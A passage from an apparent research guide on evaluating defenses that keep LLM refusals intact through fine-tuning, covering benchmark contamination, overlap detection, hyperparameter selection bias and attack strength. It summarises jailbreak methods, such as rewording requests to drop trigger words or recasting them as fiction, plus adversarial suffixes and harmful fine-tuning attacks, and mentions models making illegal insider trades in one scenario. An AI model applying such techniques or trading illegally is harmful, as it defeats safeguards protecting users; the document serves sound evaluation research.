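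It is best to leave out categories and formats in separate runs before leaving out both together. Results on GSM-Danger suggest that a new format can weaken protection even when the topic is familiar, and if a run changes both, it is unclear which one was responsible. Results from a single excluded category are also weak evidence for a general claim. Leaving out each of five groups in turn, with three seeds each, takes 15 runs, plus three undefended runs and three with the full mix, which is practical for a 7B model with LoRA. The lowest transfer score matters as much as the average, because attackers can look for the weakest category.

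The test has two limits. First, the model's original developers almost certainly covered the excluded categories in their safety training, so the test measures how well the mix preserves refusals the model already had, not whether it could teach them from scratch. Second, if a poor result leads the researcher to redesign the mix, the excluded categories have influenced the defense, so the next version must be tested on different ones.

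The reduced mixes are only for measurement. The mix used to train the released model should contain every available category and format. The scores on excluded requests are the better guide to how that model will handle kinds of requests that nobody thought to include.

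## Checking the test prompts for overlap and contamination

A leave-out test requires training the model several times, which a reader judging someone else's paper usually can't do. Comparing the test prompts with the safety data is much easier, because it requires only the two files, or sometimes just the paper's paragraph on where the data came from.

### The common prompt sets

Papers on safety retention keep returning to a handful of public sets.

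| Set | Size | Origin | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | 520 requests | An uncensored language model wrote them from a few examples | One-sentence commands |
| HEx-PHI (2023) | 330 requests in 11 categories | Researchers built it around uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit | Direct requests |
| BeaverTails (2023) | About 334,000 question-and-answer pairs, but only about 17,000 distinct questions | Questions from Anthropic's records of people trying to provoke a model, answers from a language model, safety labels from human annotators | Conversational questions |
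| HarmBench (2024) | 510 requests, 400 of them text only | Researchers wrote them after reading AI companies' usage policies | Specific commands, some with a supporting passage |
| StrongREJECT (2024) | 313 requests | New prompts plus some from earlier sets, including AdvBench | Specific requests |
| SORRY-Bench (2024) | 440 requests on 44 topics, plus 20 altered versions of each | New prompts plus material from ten earlier datasets | Direct requests, with versions in slang, other languages and ciphers |

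These sets overlap. JailbreakBench, another 2024 set, took almost half of its 100 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, so a defense that does well on AdvBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench has passed some of the same requests more than once.

Many AdvBench prompts are also very similar to one another. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured this similarity on a scale where 1 means identical. Over 70% of the prompts scored above 0.9 and more than 11% scored above 0.99, far more than in an equally large sample of GSM8K math problems. A model that refuses one prompt in a cluster of similar ones will probably refuse the rest, so AdvBench's 520 prompts give much less information than 520 distinct requests would.

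### Where recent defenses get their data

The table covers four defenses from 2025 and 2026. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (Ham, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduces one of them, Ref-Teacher, which uses a safety-trained "teacher" model to remove harmful prompts from the user's data and teach the new model to refuse. Another, SBR, uses a few harmful prompts as "anchors" and keeps the model's final internal state on them close to that of the original safe model.

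| Defense | Safety data | Attack data | Test prompts | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBR (Lu and colleagues) | 8 BeaverTails prompts | BeaverTails | 1,000 from BeaverTails | BeaverTails moderation model |
| Ref-Teacher (Ham and colleagues) | 5,000 BeaverTails prompts with refusals, 5,000 harmless Alpaca prompts | BeaverTails | 1,000 from BeaverTails | BeaverTails moderation model |
| Chance-constrained fine-tuning (Entesari and Fazlyab) | 5,000 BeaverTails pairs labeled safe | BeaverTails | 700 from BeaverTails | BeaverTails moderation model |
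| SPARD (Chen and colleagues) | BeaverTails, LatHarmful and a machine rewording of each | The same four sets | The same four sets | GPT-4o-mini |

For the first three, a single collection supplies both the harmful requests used at every stage and the judge. Other researchers keep the sources separate. The two studies of DER, for example, used safety data from WildJailbreak and test prompts from other collections.

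All four papers in the table separate their training and test data. If the split is by question, this keeps a model from scoring well by refusing prompts it saw word for word in training. BeaverTails has about twenty answers for each question, so a random split of the question-answer pairs would put many questions in both the training and test sets.

The two halves of a disjoint split still have similar topics and wording, because both contain questions that the same group of people asked a chatbot. They also share the same labeling rules. If the BeaverTails annotators tended to overlook some kind of harm, the safety data will contain few refusals of it, the test will contain few prompts about it, and a judge trained on their labels may miss it in the replies.

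Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found that adding more BeaverTails safety examples could make a model slightly more harmful, while adding more examples from another collection kept helping. They suspect that many of the BeaverTails answers labeled "safe" are neutral replies rather than refusals. That may partly explain why training on 5,000 such pairs raised Llama-3.1-8B's harmful score before any attack in Entesari and Fazlyab's experiment.

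The shared source makes SBR's most striking result hard to interpret. With a single anchor prompt, the harmful score fell from 67.8% to 6%. Lu and colleagues conclude that the method captures what refusals have in common and does not overfit to the anchors. The model did generalize, since one prompt can't contain paraphrases of 1,000 others. But a test made of BeaverTails questions can't show whether it generalized to harmful requests at large or only to questions that sound like BeaverTails.

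Test results can also be misleading when a defense's training data comes from the same source as the attack data, particularly if the defense is a filter. Ham and colleagues trained a filter on BeaverTails and Alpaca, then used it to clean user data that contained BeaverTails attacks. With no other defense, fine-tuning on the filtered data gave an average harmful score of 1.7%, down from 36.8%. A real attacker would be unlikely to take prompts from the dataset the provider used to train its filter.

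### Four kinds of overlap

**Exact copies** are test prompts that also appear in the safety mix. A low ASR on them shows only that the model learned its training examples.

**Paraphrases** make the same request in other words. SPARD's data shows how they can end up on both sides of a careful split. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini turn BeaverTails questions into commands, such as "How do I poison food?" into "Describe methods to poison food." They then divided each of their four sets into 90% for training and 10% for testing. If they divided the original and reworded sets independently, about nine in ten test questions would have a paraphrase in the pool of candidate safety data. Chen and colleagues do not say whether the splits kept each pair together. The damage is probably limited, because the selected safety examples make up only 3% of the fine-tuning data and most of the paraphrases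 would not be selected.

**A common source** means that the prompts differ but come from the same people or the same model. This is the most frequent kind of overlap in the table above and the hardest to quantify, because no single pair of prompts looks suspicious.

**Contamination of the base model** happens before anyone applies a defense. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), this usually happens when people copy a new benchmark into code repositories, forums and derivative datasets, and web scrapers collect the copies. Restricting access to the original doesn't fully prevent this, since test items can still enter the training data through aggregated datasets or another model's output.

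Contamination raises scores on ordinary benchmarks. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six reasoning benchmarks. The model's average accuracy on those benchmarks was 53.3%, compared with 42.5% after training on 15,000 clean examples. The gain was 18 points on one math contest and zero on another.

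It is harder to predict how contamination affects results on harmful prompts. A leaked math benchmark usually includes the answers, but a leaked list of harmful requests includes no refusals. Online, the same requests appear with refusals in some documents and with successful jailbreaks in others. If a developer used AdvBench in safety training, the model may keep refusing those prompts after fine-tuning has weakened its other refusals. This would fit the results of Lyu and colleagues, whose undefended model failed far less often on AdvBench than on DirectHarm4 after math training, although AdvBench's blunt wording could explain the difference just as well. Contamination of this sort shrinks a defense's measured gain to almost nothing rather than inflating it, because the undefended model benefits too.

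### Detecting overlap

The simplest check is to search for word sequences that appear in both the safety mix and the test set. It is fast, and any match is easy to verify by reading. But the usual settings suit long documents. A common rule requires 13 matching words in a row, and many harmful prompts are shorter than that. A shorter window produces false matches, because a phrase like "Write a tutorial on how to" appears in dozens of unrelated prompts. Either window misses paraphrases. For example, the longest sequence that the two food-poisoning prompts share is "poison food".

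Comparing embeddings finds more of these. An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. The evaluator finds each test prompt's nearest neighbor in the mix and flags the pair if their similarity exceeds a threshold.

No single similarity threshold works everywhere. Chen and colleagues compared their candidate safety examples with fine-tuning data made of math problems and BeaverTails attacks, and 69% of the candidates had a similarity above 0.9 to at least one example in that data, so a cutoff of 0.9 would be nearly useless with that embedding. A better way to choose a cutoff is to write fifty paraphrases of known prompts, see how they score, and then read the pairs near the cutoff. But embeddings tend to track topic more than intent. They may score a question about how banks detect stolen cards close to one about how to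 use a stolen card, and miss a familiar request hidden in a long story.

An evaluator can also write a new paraphrase of each test prompt, keeping the request the same, and compare the attack success rate (ASR) on the two versions. If ASR is much higher on the paraphrases, the refusals depended partly on the original wording. This test doesn't require access to the training data, so it is useful for closed models. It can't detect topics shared by the training data and the test prompts, because the paraphrases keep the same topics. It can also give a false alarm if paraphrasing makes a request vaguer or more polite.

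*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) probed base models more directly, by giving four public models a few items from each of 20 benchmarks and letting them continue the text. Some wrote out other test items in full, including options and answers that weren't in the input. The same probe would work on a harmful-prompt set such as AdvBench, by giving the model ten prompts in file order and checking whether it produces the eleventh. Success is strong evidence of exposure, but failure is only weak evidence against it, because a model can learn from text without being able to recite it.

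The same work proposes an "Anti-Hack score", which counts every leaked item as wrong and keeps the total number of items unchanged. The equivalent for ASR would count the response to every leaked prompt as harmful. This gives a worst-case ASR, but it combines the model's failures with flaws in the benchmark. Reporting results for leaked and clean prompts separately is more informative.

### What one average can hide

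Suppose a search finds that 300 of a test set's 500 prompts closely resemble examples in the safety mix. The defended model gives harmful answers to 3 of those 300 and to 40 of the other 200.

ASR = (0.60 × 1%) + (0.40 × 20%) = 0.6% + 8.0% = 8.6%

The model fails on one in five of the prompts that the mix didn't prepare it for, but a paper would report the average of 8.6%, which looks like a good result. The average also depends on how many of the test prompts have relatives in the mix. If 90% had them, the same model would score 2.9%.

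The gap between 1% and 20% is not yet proof of overfitting, because the 200 unrelated prompts may simply be harder. The undefended model helps to separate the two explanations. Here are two sets of undefended results that would both be compatible with the 8.6%:

| Test prompts | ASR with the defense | Undefended ASR, case A | Undefended ASR, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With close relatives in the mix | 1% | 50% | 3% |
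| Without | 20% | 50% | 60% |

In case A, fine-tuning damaged both groups equally, but the defense prevented 98% of the harmful answers on overlapping prompts and 60% on unrelated ones. The overall gain is 41.4 points and the gain on unrelated prompts is 30, so overlap accounts for at least 11 points of the apparent benefit. It could account for more, because the unrelated prompts still come from the same source. In case B, the defense prevented two-thirds of the harmful answers in each group, so difficulty explains the whole gap between them.

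Real results will usually fall somewhere between these cases. With 200 prompts, an ASR of 20% also has a margin of error of about 5.5 points. An evaluator who can retrain the model should replace the close relatives in the mix with other examples, retrain, and test the same 300 prompts again. If their ASR stays near 1%, the relatives weren't responsible for the low ASR.

### Trigger words or harder prompts?

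A test set can also be too easy in a way that a search for related training prompts won't detect. If harmful prompts in both the training and test data contain words like "steal", "illegally" and "without getting caught", a model can pass by reacting to those words.

Golchin and Wetter tested this on AdvBench and HarmBench. After removing near-duplicates, they had a language model rewrite each request. It replaced words with negative connotations, so that "manipulate" might become "impact", and moved real people and institutions into a game world or an abstract story, while keeping every detail that would carry over to the real world. A second model judged the replies, and an attack counted as successful only if the reply was both unsafe and usable in practice. The average attack success rate rose from about 4% to 88% on AdvBench and from about 11% to 81% on HarmBench. It rose for every model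 tested, including Gemini 3 Pro.

They conclude that refusals on these benchmarks depend mostly on trigger words. The experiment doesn't quite support that, because the rewriting changed more than the words. Moving a request into fiction is itself an old jailbreak. Neutral wording can also make a request ambiguous. For example, a tutorial on getting people to do things they wouldn't normally choose to do could be about sales or coaching. Requiring a practical, harmful reply partly answers this objection, but some of the rise surely comes from prompts that are harder for both people and models to recognize as harmful. The study also tested released models rather than models fine-tuned with a retention method, so it provides only indirect evidence about those methods.

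*The Illusion of Intent* reports something similar for probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations to detect malicious requests. When the researchers removed the most telling words, the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and a value below 0.10 means the probes ranked the harmless prompt higher more than 90% of the time. If removing the words had only made the task harder, AUROC would have moved toward 0.5, so the probes were evidently relying on vocabulary. The same may not be true of the model's refusals, which may draw on more information than the probes use.

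Refusals of harmless prompts are more direct evidence about the models. After plain replay, Mistral refused far more of the harmless requests that sound dangerous. It had become more sensitive to alarming language or topics. The difficulty of recognizing harm can't explain the increase, because these requests contain no harm to recognize.

Ham and colleagues provide a rare comparison that separates difficulty from training source. They measured how well several detectors distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, using F1, a score that penalizes both missed harm and false alarms. They used the same harmless prompts each time.

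| Detector | Tuned on BeaverTails | F1 on BeaverTails | F1 on JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ref-Teacher | Yes | 93.4 | 79.8 |
| Linear classifier | Yes | 83.5 | 69.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | No | 64.1 | 88.7 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | No | 67.8 | 74.7 |

Only the two detectors tuned on BeaverTails did worse on JailbreakBench. If its prompts were simply harder, every detector would have done worse. This pattern is what one would expect if training on a source gives an advantage on that source beyond the difficulty of its prompts. However, the detectors differ in other ways too, including what their makers count as harmful, and these results again measure detection, not refusal. With only the Ref-Teacher row, the drop of nearly 14 points could have been attributed to harder prompts.

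A cleaner test of trigger words would write a harmful and a harmless version of each request, each in both alarming and neutral language, with the same length and format and no fictional setting. Human raters would first confirm that the harmful version is still plainly harmful in neutral language. The evaluator would then run all four versions on the model before fine-tuning, after undefended fine-tuning, and after fine-tuning with the defense. If the defense restores refusals for both alarming versions, including the harmless one, but for neither neutral version, it has preserved a reaction to alarming words rather than to harmful requests.

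### Can publishing a prompt make models fail it?

Contamination usually makes a model look better than it is. Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, a report in a research newsletter, argues that published safety prompts can do the opposite and create blind spots. It uses one scenario, first published in November 2023, in which an AI assistant can trade on inside information. The researchers wrote 200 rewordings, some close to the original in length and others much shorter or longer, and ran every version 100 times on each model.

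Qwen 3 made the illegal trade in about 31% of runs with the published prompt and almost never with much shorter or longer versions. Llama 3.3 did so in over 85% of runs with the published prompt and almost never with much shorter ones. Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade with any version of the prompt.

The design can't show that publication caused these failures. Aithos inferred exposure from the models' training cutoff dates, some of which are community estimates, and did not test whether any model had memorized the prompt. Claude Haiku 3, which should not have seen the prompt, also failed more often on the published version and on rewordings of similar length. For Qwen 3, those rewordings drew about as many failures as the original, so length or structure is a likelier explanation than memory. There is also a selection effect. The scenario became well known because it got GPT-4 to misbehave,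 and a prompt chosen for that reason will tend to produce more failures than its rewordings, even in a model that has never seen it.

The experiment does show that testing only one wording can be very misleading. An evaluator would have rated Llama 3.3 almost completely unsafe in this scenario using only the published prompt, and almost perfectly safe using only a short version. To test the claim about publication, researchers would need to train two copies of one model, add the prompt to the training data of only one, and compare their failure rates on the original prompt and the rewordings.

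## Setting the method's hyperparameters without using the test set

A search for overlapping text can't show whether researchers chose a defense's settings based on scores on the test prompts. The bias from choosing settings this way depends on how many they tried and how noisy each score was.

### What there is to choose

Researchers call the settings that a person fixes before training hyperparameters. Most defenses have between one and four of their own.

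| Setting | Example | Effect of a stricter value |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing ratio | Alssum and colleagues made the safety mix 5% of the task data | More refusals, including refusals of harmless requests |
| Penalty strength | Entesari and Fazlyab ran Booster, which penalizes easy harmful learning, with a weight of 5 | More resistance to harmful training, often with some loss of ability |
| Projection threshold | They set SafeLoRA's to 0.5 | SafeLoRA replaces more of the user's update, so the model learns less of the task |
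| Schedule | They had Lisa alternate 100 safety steps with 900 task steps | Less time on the task |
| Stopping point | They gave Vaccine 20 passes through the safety data | Depends on the method |

Other settings, such as the learning rate, the system prompt and the sampling temperature (which controls how random the model's word choices are), belong to the experiment rather than the method. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found that published safety benchmarks use temperatures from 0.01 to 1.0.

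Nearly all of these settings trade safety against usefulness, so choosing values only for the lowest ASR tends to produce a model that refuses too much or has barely learned its task.

### The best of twenty equal settings

*Patterns, predictions, and actions*, a machine-learning textbook, warns that when a model is chosen for its low test error, that error will underestimate the true error, "sometimes substantially". The size of this effect is easy to calculate for ASR.

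Suppose a researcher tries 20 settings that all have a true ASR of 10%, and tests each on the 330 prompts of HEx-PHI. The standard error of each score is

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 330) = 1.65 percentage points

If 20 settings all have a true score of 10%, and their measured scores have a standard deviation of 1.65 percentage points, some will score 8% by luck and others 12%. The researcher keeps the setting with the lowest score. On average, the lowest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the chosen setting should score about 10 − 1.87 × 1.65 = 6.9%, although it is no better than the rest.

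The errors aren't really independent, because every setting faces the same 330 prompts. If the set happens to contain unusually easy requests, all 20 scores fall together, which doesn't help one setting beat another. With a correlation of *r* between the errors, the formula becomes

expected best score = true ASR − *c* × standard error × √(1 − *r*)

where *c* depends on the number of settings tried. It is 1.16 for 5 settings, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

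| Settings tried | 330 prompts, independent errors | 330 prompts, correlation 0.5 | 1,000 prompts, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.1% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 6.9% | 7.8% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 5.9% | 7.1% | 8.3% |

A bias of 2.2 points is minor if the defense cut ASR from 70% to 10%. It matters more when a paper ranks defenses, because their scores can be close. On Qwen-3.5-4B with SST-2, the three best defenses in Entesari and Fazlyab's comparison scored 34.0%, 36.3% and 37.1%.

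The inflation is also close to its largest when all the settings are equally good. If one setting is much better than the others, it is selected for that reason, and its score is hardly inflated.

The formula covers only luck in the draw of prompts, not the advantage of settings that happen to suit one source, such as BeaverTails.

### Luck in the training run

Two training runs with identical settings give different models, because the order of the examples and other details are random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and the larger Mistral-7B on two harmless instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated each run with five seeds and tested the resulting models on the 440 basic prompts of SORRY-Bench.

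In the most extreme case, the Llama model trained for four passes through Dolly complied with 73% of the harmful prompts under one seed and 82% under another. A range of 9 points across five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4. Most of the other cases varied less.

Some of that variation came from sampling the replies at a temperature of 0.7. Repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores. One model refused to write an insulting message about Asian students, then wrote it on another try. Setting the temperature to zero removes this noise, but the differences between seeds remain.

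Entesari and Fazlyab ran each defense with three seeds. On Qwen-3.5-4B with SST-2, the standard deviations ranged from 1.3 to 5.1 points. Their own method had a standard deviation of 3.2 points, more than its lead over the runner-up.

Random variation between training runs makes selection bias worse, because it is mostly independent from one setting to the next. In the example with 20 settings and a correlation of 0.5, adding a standard deviation of 2 points between runs raises the standard deviation of the noise that differs between settings to √(0.5 × 1.65² + 2²) = 2.3 points. The expected best score then falls from 7.8% to 5.7%, so the researcher would report little more than half the true ASR without doing anything that looks improper.

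Part of this luck is real, because a lucky run may produce a model that does refuse more often. A company that releases that model keeps the benefit. But a paper usually makes a claim about a method, and the next person to run the method should expect an average result.

### What papers disclose about tuning

The usual way to avoid tuning hyperparameters on the test set is to choose them using a validation set, a separate group of prompts. Researchers handled this differently in three safety papers from 2026.

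Entesari and Fazlyab tried nine combinations of their method's three settings on Qwen-3.5-4B with SST-2, which is also one of the cases in their main results. They don't mention using separate validation prompts for the search. The harmful scores ranged from 30.0% to 35.0%, and they adopted a combination that scored 32.0% rather than the one with the lowest score. Differences between seeds could easily produce a spread that large. The search probably inflated their result very little, but readers can tell this only because they published all nine scores.

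Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested six defenses under long fine-tuning attacks. They chose the configurations for four of the defenses using a validation objective that combined harmfulness and general ability. The ability part used the same 600 questions as the published results, and they state that these questions are therefore not an independent test. The reuse probably inflates the measured general ability of the defended models, but it matters less for harmfulness, the paper's main subject.

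In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran seven defenses at the default settings from the original papers, then tuned two in a further experiment. For those two, they used the StrongREJECT score both to choose the settings and to measure the outcome. StrongREJECT rates each reply from 0 to 1 for how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is.

Three papers are too few to show how common any of these practices are. They are better documented in continual learning, the field that supplied defenses such as DER and LwF. In *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, Cha and Cho (2024) name several published studies that tuned directly on test data. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) openly did the same. It argued that a separate validation set would add little, because tuning on data from every task already breaks the rule that a continual learning system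 sees each task only once and in order.

That argument applies to fine-tuning services too. A provider has to set up its defense before it sees the customers' data, so an evaluation that chooses hyperparameters separately for each task measures performance that no customer would get.

### Tuning against a weak attack

TamperBench's tuning experiment shows that settings can fit an attack as well as a set of prompts. Several of the defenses had failed against a full-strength LoRA attack, but their inventors had designed them with weaker attackers in mind. Hossain and colleagues therefore built a weakened version of the attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. They tuned two defenses against it on each of three models. One was Booster, and the other was a version of TAR. The procedure had three steps:

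1. Search 40 configurations of the weakened attack on the undefended model and keep the most damaging one.
2. Hold that attack fixed and search for the defense settings that give the lowest harmfulness score after it.
3. Search again for the best configuration of both the weak and the strong attack, this time against the tuned defense.

Under the weakened attack, tuning Booster cut the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Tuning helped less elsewhere, lowering Booster's score from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B and the TAR variant's score from 0.39 to 0.22 on the instruction-tuned version. Under the strong attack, every defense scored at least 0.82, whether tuned or left at its default settings.

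A change of attack produced the gap between 0.07 and 0.82, so the prompts can't explain it. If the settings had only fitted the prompts, the tuned defense would have failed on new prompts under the same weak attack. Instead, it failed when the attacker trained harder, and a larger or newer prompt set would not have revealed the problem in advance. On Qwen3-8B, the benchmark gain was 0.49 and the gain under the strong attack was close to zero.

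The third step makes the improvement under weak attacks more credible. The attacker searched again after the defender had finished tuning, so the tuned Booster resists a range of short, lightly poisoned runs, not just the one configuration used for tuning. A provider that can limit customers to 64 steps and 2% harmful data might benefit from the tuned method. Presenting the score of 0.07 as evidence of resistance to fine-tuning attacks in general would be overfitting.

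Nobody tuned the defenses against the strong attack, so the experiment doesn't show whether doing so would have worked. Perhaps no setting of Booster can withstand that attack, in which case the method's limits matter more than which attack is used for tuning.

### When reusing a test set does little harm

Repeatedly checking ideas against held-out data can inflate the accuracy measured on it, even if no model is trained on it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this with a simulation in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, and used half for training and held out the rest. The simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the held-out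 half was over 63%, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50% on random labels.

Their remedy lets the analyst use the held-out data only through a program. For each idea, the program compares the training score with the held-out score. If the two are close, it returns only the training score. If they differ, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. The analyst therefore learns almost nothing about the held-out examples except when an idea has overfitted the training data.

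Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed something simpler for competition leaderboards. Their system releases a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. They also worked out how the error grows with the number of attempts *k* and the number of test examples *n*:

- If all attempts are fixed in advance, it grows like √(log *k* ÷ *n*).
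- If each attempt can depend on earlier scores, the ordinary leaderboard's error can grow like √(*k* ÷ *n*).
- With the Ladder, it grows no faster than the cube root of (log *k* ÷ *n*).

Increasing the number of attempts from 20 to 200 raises the first quantity by one third, more than triples the second, and raises the third quantity by about one fifth.

The middle case requires an analyst to exploit the test set deliberately, by submitting random answers, keeping the submissions that happened to do better than chance, and combining them by majority vote. Someone adjusting three settings of a defense can't do anything comparable. But safety researchers often read the failures, which these formulas don't cover. If a defense has an ASR of 10% on HEx-PHI, the 33 harmful replies show exactly which requests it misses. A researcher who then adds safety examples on those topics has used far more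 information from the test set than the score alone.

Heavy reuse of test sets has done surprisingly little harm in other parts of machine learning. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) summarizes two studies from 2019. Recht and colleagues tested image classifiers on new data for ImageNet, a benchmark that researchers had reused for years, and the models ranked in nearly the same order as before. Roelofs and colleagues studied contests on Kaggle, a website where entrants see their scores on a public test set during a contest, but scores on a separate, private set determine the winner. According to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), the Kaggle study covered more than a hundred contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had earlier found the same in a single contest with 1,785 valid submissions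 and 3,600 public test examples.

Safety sets lack several of the conditions that may explain these results, most obviously a large number of examples. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes testing many models on ten thousand or more examples as little cause for concern, provided that nobody used the test results to design the models. With 10,000 prompts instead of HEx-PHI's 330, the 2.2-point bias in the earlier example would be 0.4 points.

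The number of possible answers also affects the risk of overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), which found overtuning in about 40% of the hyperparameter searches it analyzed, cites theoretical work showing that a reused test set is harder to overfit when there are many classes. A safety prompt has only two outcomes, and the right one is known in advance. A model can therefore get a perfect ASR by refusing every prompt, whereas giving the same answer for every image would score poorly on ImageNet.

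Reusing a test set does less harm when the models being compared are similar (*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, 2019), and different settings of one defense often produce similar models. If their errors had a correlation of 0.9, the best of 20 settings would score 9.0% instead of 7.8%. Random variation between training runs reduces this protection somewhat.

Kaggle's public and private sets come from the same source, so comparing them can reveal overfitting to particular examples but not to the source. The ImageNet result concerns rankings, which can stay the same even if every score is inflated. Both are therefore weak evidence about whether a defense will handle unfamiliar requests and how often it will fail. A more direct test would be to write new prompts by the same method as HEx-PHI's and rerun a dozen published defenses on both the original and new prompts.

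### Tuning on some tasks and testing on others

Cha and Cho proposed a stricter separation for continual learning, in which settings chosen on one dataset have to work on another. To tune each method, they draw 30 random combinations of settings and run each combination with five different orderings of the classes. They then freeze the best combination and score the method only on a second dataset with the same structure, such as the same number of tasks and of classes per task.

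Cha and Cho applied this to image classifiers in more than 8,000 experiments. In one comparison, each phase used 100 ImageNet classes, with no class in common. During tuning, newer methods generally did better than older ones, as their papers had reported. On the second set of classes, two of the newest methods did significantly worse than several older ones. A third kept failing during training with some seeds, so they couldn't report a score for it. One method from 2021 performed well in both phases.

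Image classifiers are very different from chat models. Some of these failures may also have occurred because the methods are unusually sensitive to their settings, rather than because researchers overfitted a benchmark. Either way, a method that works only after tuning on the user's own data isn't much help to a user who can't do that tuning.

Entesari and Fazlyab's results allow a rough version of this check. They tuned their method's hyperparameters on one combination of model and task, then used the same settings on eight others. Their method had the lowest harmful score of all the defenses on the tuned combination, but on only three of the other eight. We would expect this if tuning had given the method a small advantage on that combination, but most of the differences are within the variation between seeds. On math, the defenses with lower harmful scores than theirs also learned less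 of the task. The pattern therefore justifies little more than looking at the eight untuned cases first.

A full version for retention methods would use a different task, source of harmful prompts and attack in each of the two phases. TamperBench's experiment suggests that changing the attack may matter most.

### Tuning the rivals as well

A comparison is fair only if the other defenses get the same chance to find good settings. In the earlier example, a new method that gets 20 tries will look 2.2 points better than an equally good rival that gets one, or 4.3 points better once training luck is included. Tuning may also give the new method a real improvement that the rival had no chance to get.

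Researchers commonly run competing methods at the settings recommended in the original papers, as Entesari and Fazlyab did wherever they could. But the methods' developers chose those settings for other models and attacks. In TamperBench, Booster's default settings lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by 14 points, while tuned settings lowered it by 8. A paper that used only the defaults would have made Booster look considerably more damaging to capability than it needs to be. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* notes that a systematic comparison of these methods across models and settings is still lacking, so researchers have no neutral source of well-tuned values to copy.

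Giving each method the same number of tries isn't perfectly fair either, because twenty tries cover the range of SafeLoRA's single threshold very well but cover three interacting settings thinly. Still, being harder to tune is a real disadvantage of the more complicated method, and its users would face it too.

### A procedure for tuning

1. **Divide the material before the first run.** Put prompts, tasks and attacks into a tuning group and a final group. Keep rewordings of the same request together, and take the final prompts from another source. One possibility is to tune on SST-2 and Alpaca with BeaverTails questions, and to save GSM8K, a code task and HEx-PHI for the end.
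2. **Write down the rule for choosing.** It might be the lowest ASR among settings that keep task accuracy within 2 points of undefended fine-tuning and refusals of harmless requests within 5 points of the original model.
3. **Fix the budget.** For example, run 20 settings with one seed each, then rerun the best four with four new seeds each and choose using only the new runs. This takes 36 runs per method for each tuning task. Ignoring the scores from the first round removes most of the luck that got those four settings selected.
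4. **Give every rival the same budget**, including the plain safety mix, which is often the strongest simple alternative. Publish the ranges searched and all the scores.
5. **Freeze everything and open the final group once.** This includes the judge, the system prompt and the temperature. The final test can use several new seeds, but no choice may depend on its results.
6. **Retire the final group if it leads to a change.** Once a researcher has adjusted the defense in response to those prompts, they are tuning data, and the next version needs new ones.

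During tuning, a version of the Ladder's margin helps a researcher judge whether a new setting is really better than the current one. The margin is the square root of the number of prompts on which the two settings give different outcomes. If they disagree on 30 of 330 prompts, the margin is about 5.5, so the new setting should produce at least six fewer harmful replies before it replaces the old one. Blum and Hardt use a margin of about this size and describe it as a rule of thumb, since it doesn't correct for the number of comparisons.

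Someone with only one small prompt set can still avoid most of the selection bias. They can split the 330 prompts in half, choose settings on the first half and score them on the second, then swap the halves and average the two scores. Every prompt then counts toward the result, and none is used to score settings it was also used to choose. The two halves may favor different settings, so the average describes the tuning procedure instead of one final configuration. The prompts also still come from only one source of requests.

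## Choosing held-out prompts, formats and judges

Even after careful tuning, the choice of final test prompts can determine whether a defense appears to work, and whether there appears to be any damage for it to prevent. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K math problems with a plain chat template and no safety data, then tested it with several kinds of harmful prompts.

| Test prompts | ASR of the original model | ASR after math training |
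|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| DirectHarm4 | 2.75% | 11.00% |
| GSM-Danger (math problems that end in a harmful request) | 4% | 22% |
| JailbreakBench requests with adversarial suffixes | 4% | 36.7% |

The suffixes in the last row are strings of characters that an algorithm had optimized to break the original model's refusals.

The math training looks harmless on AdvBench. The model failed on one of the 520 prompts before training and on one or two afterwards, so a safety-retention method that did nothing would have received a nearly perfect score. But ASR quadrupled on DirectHarm4, which also consists of direct commands.

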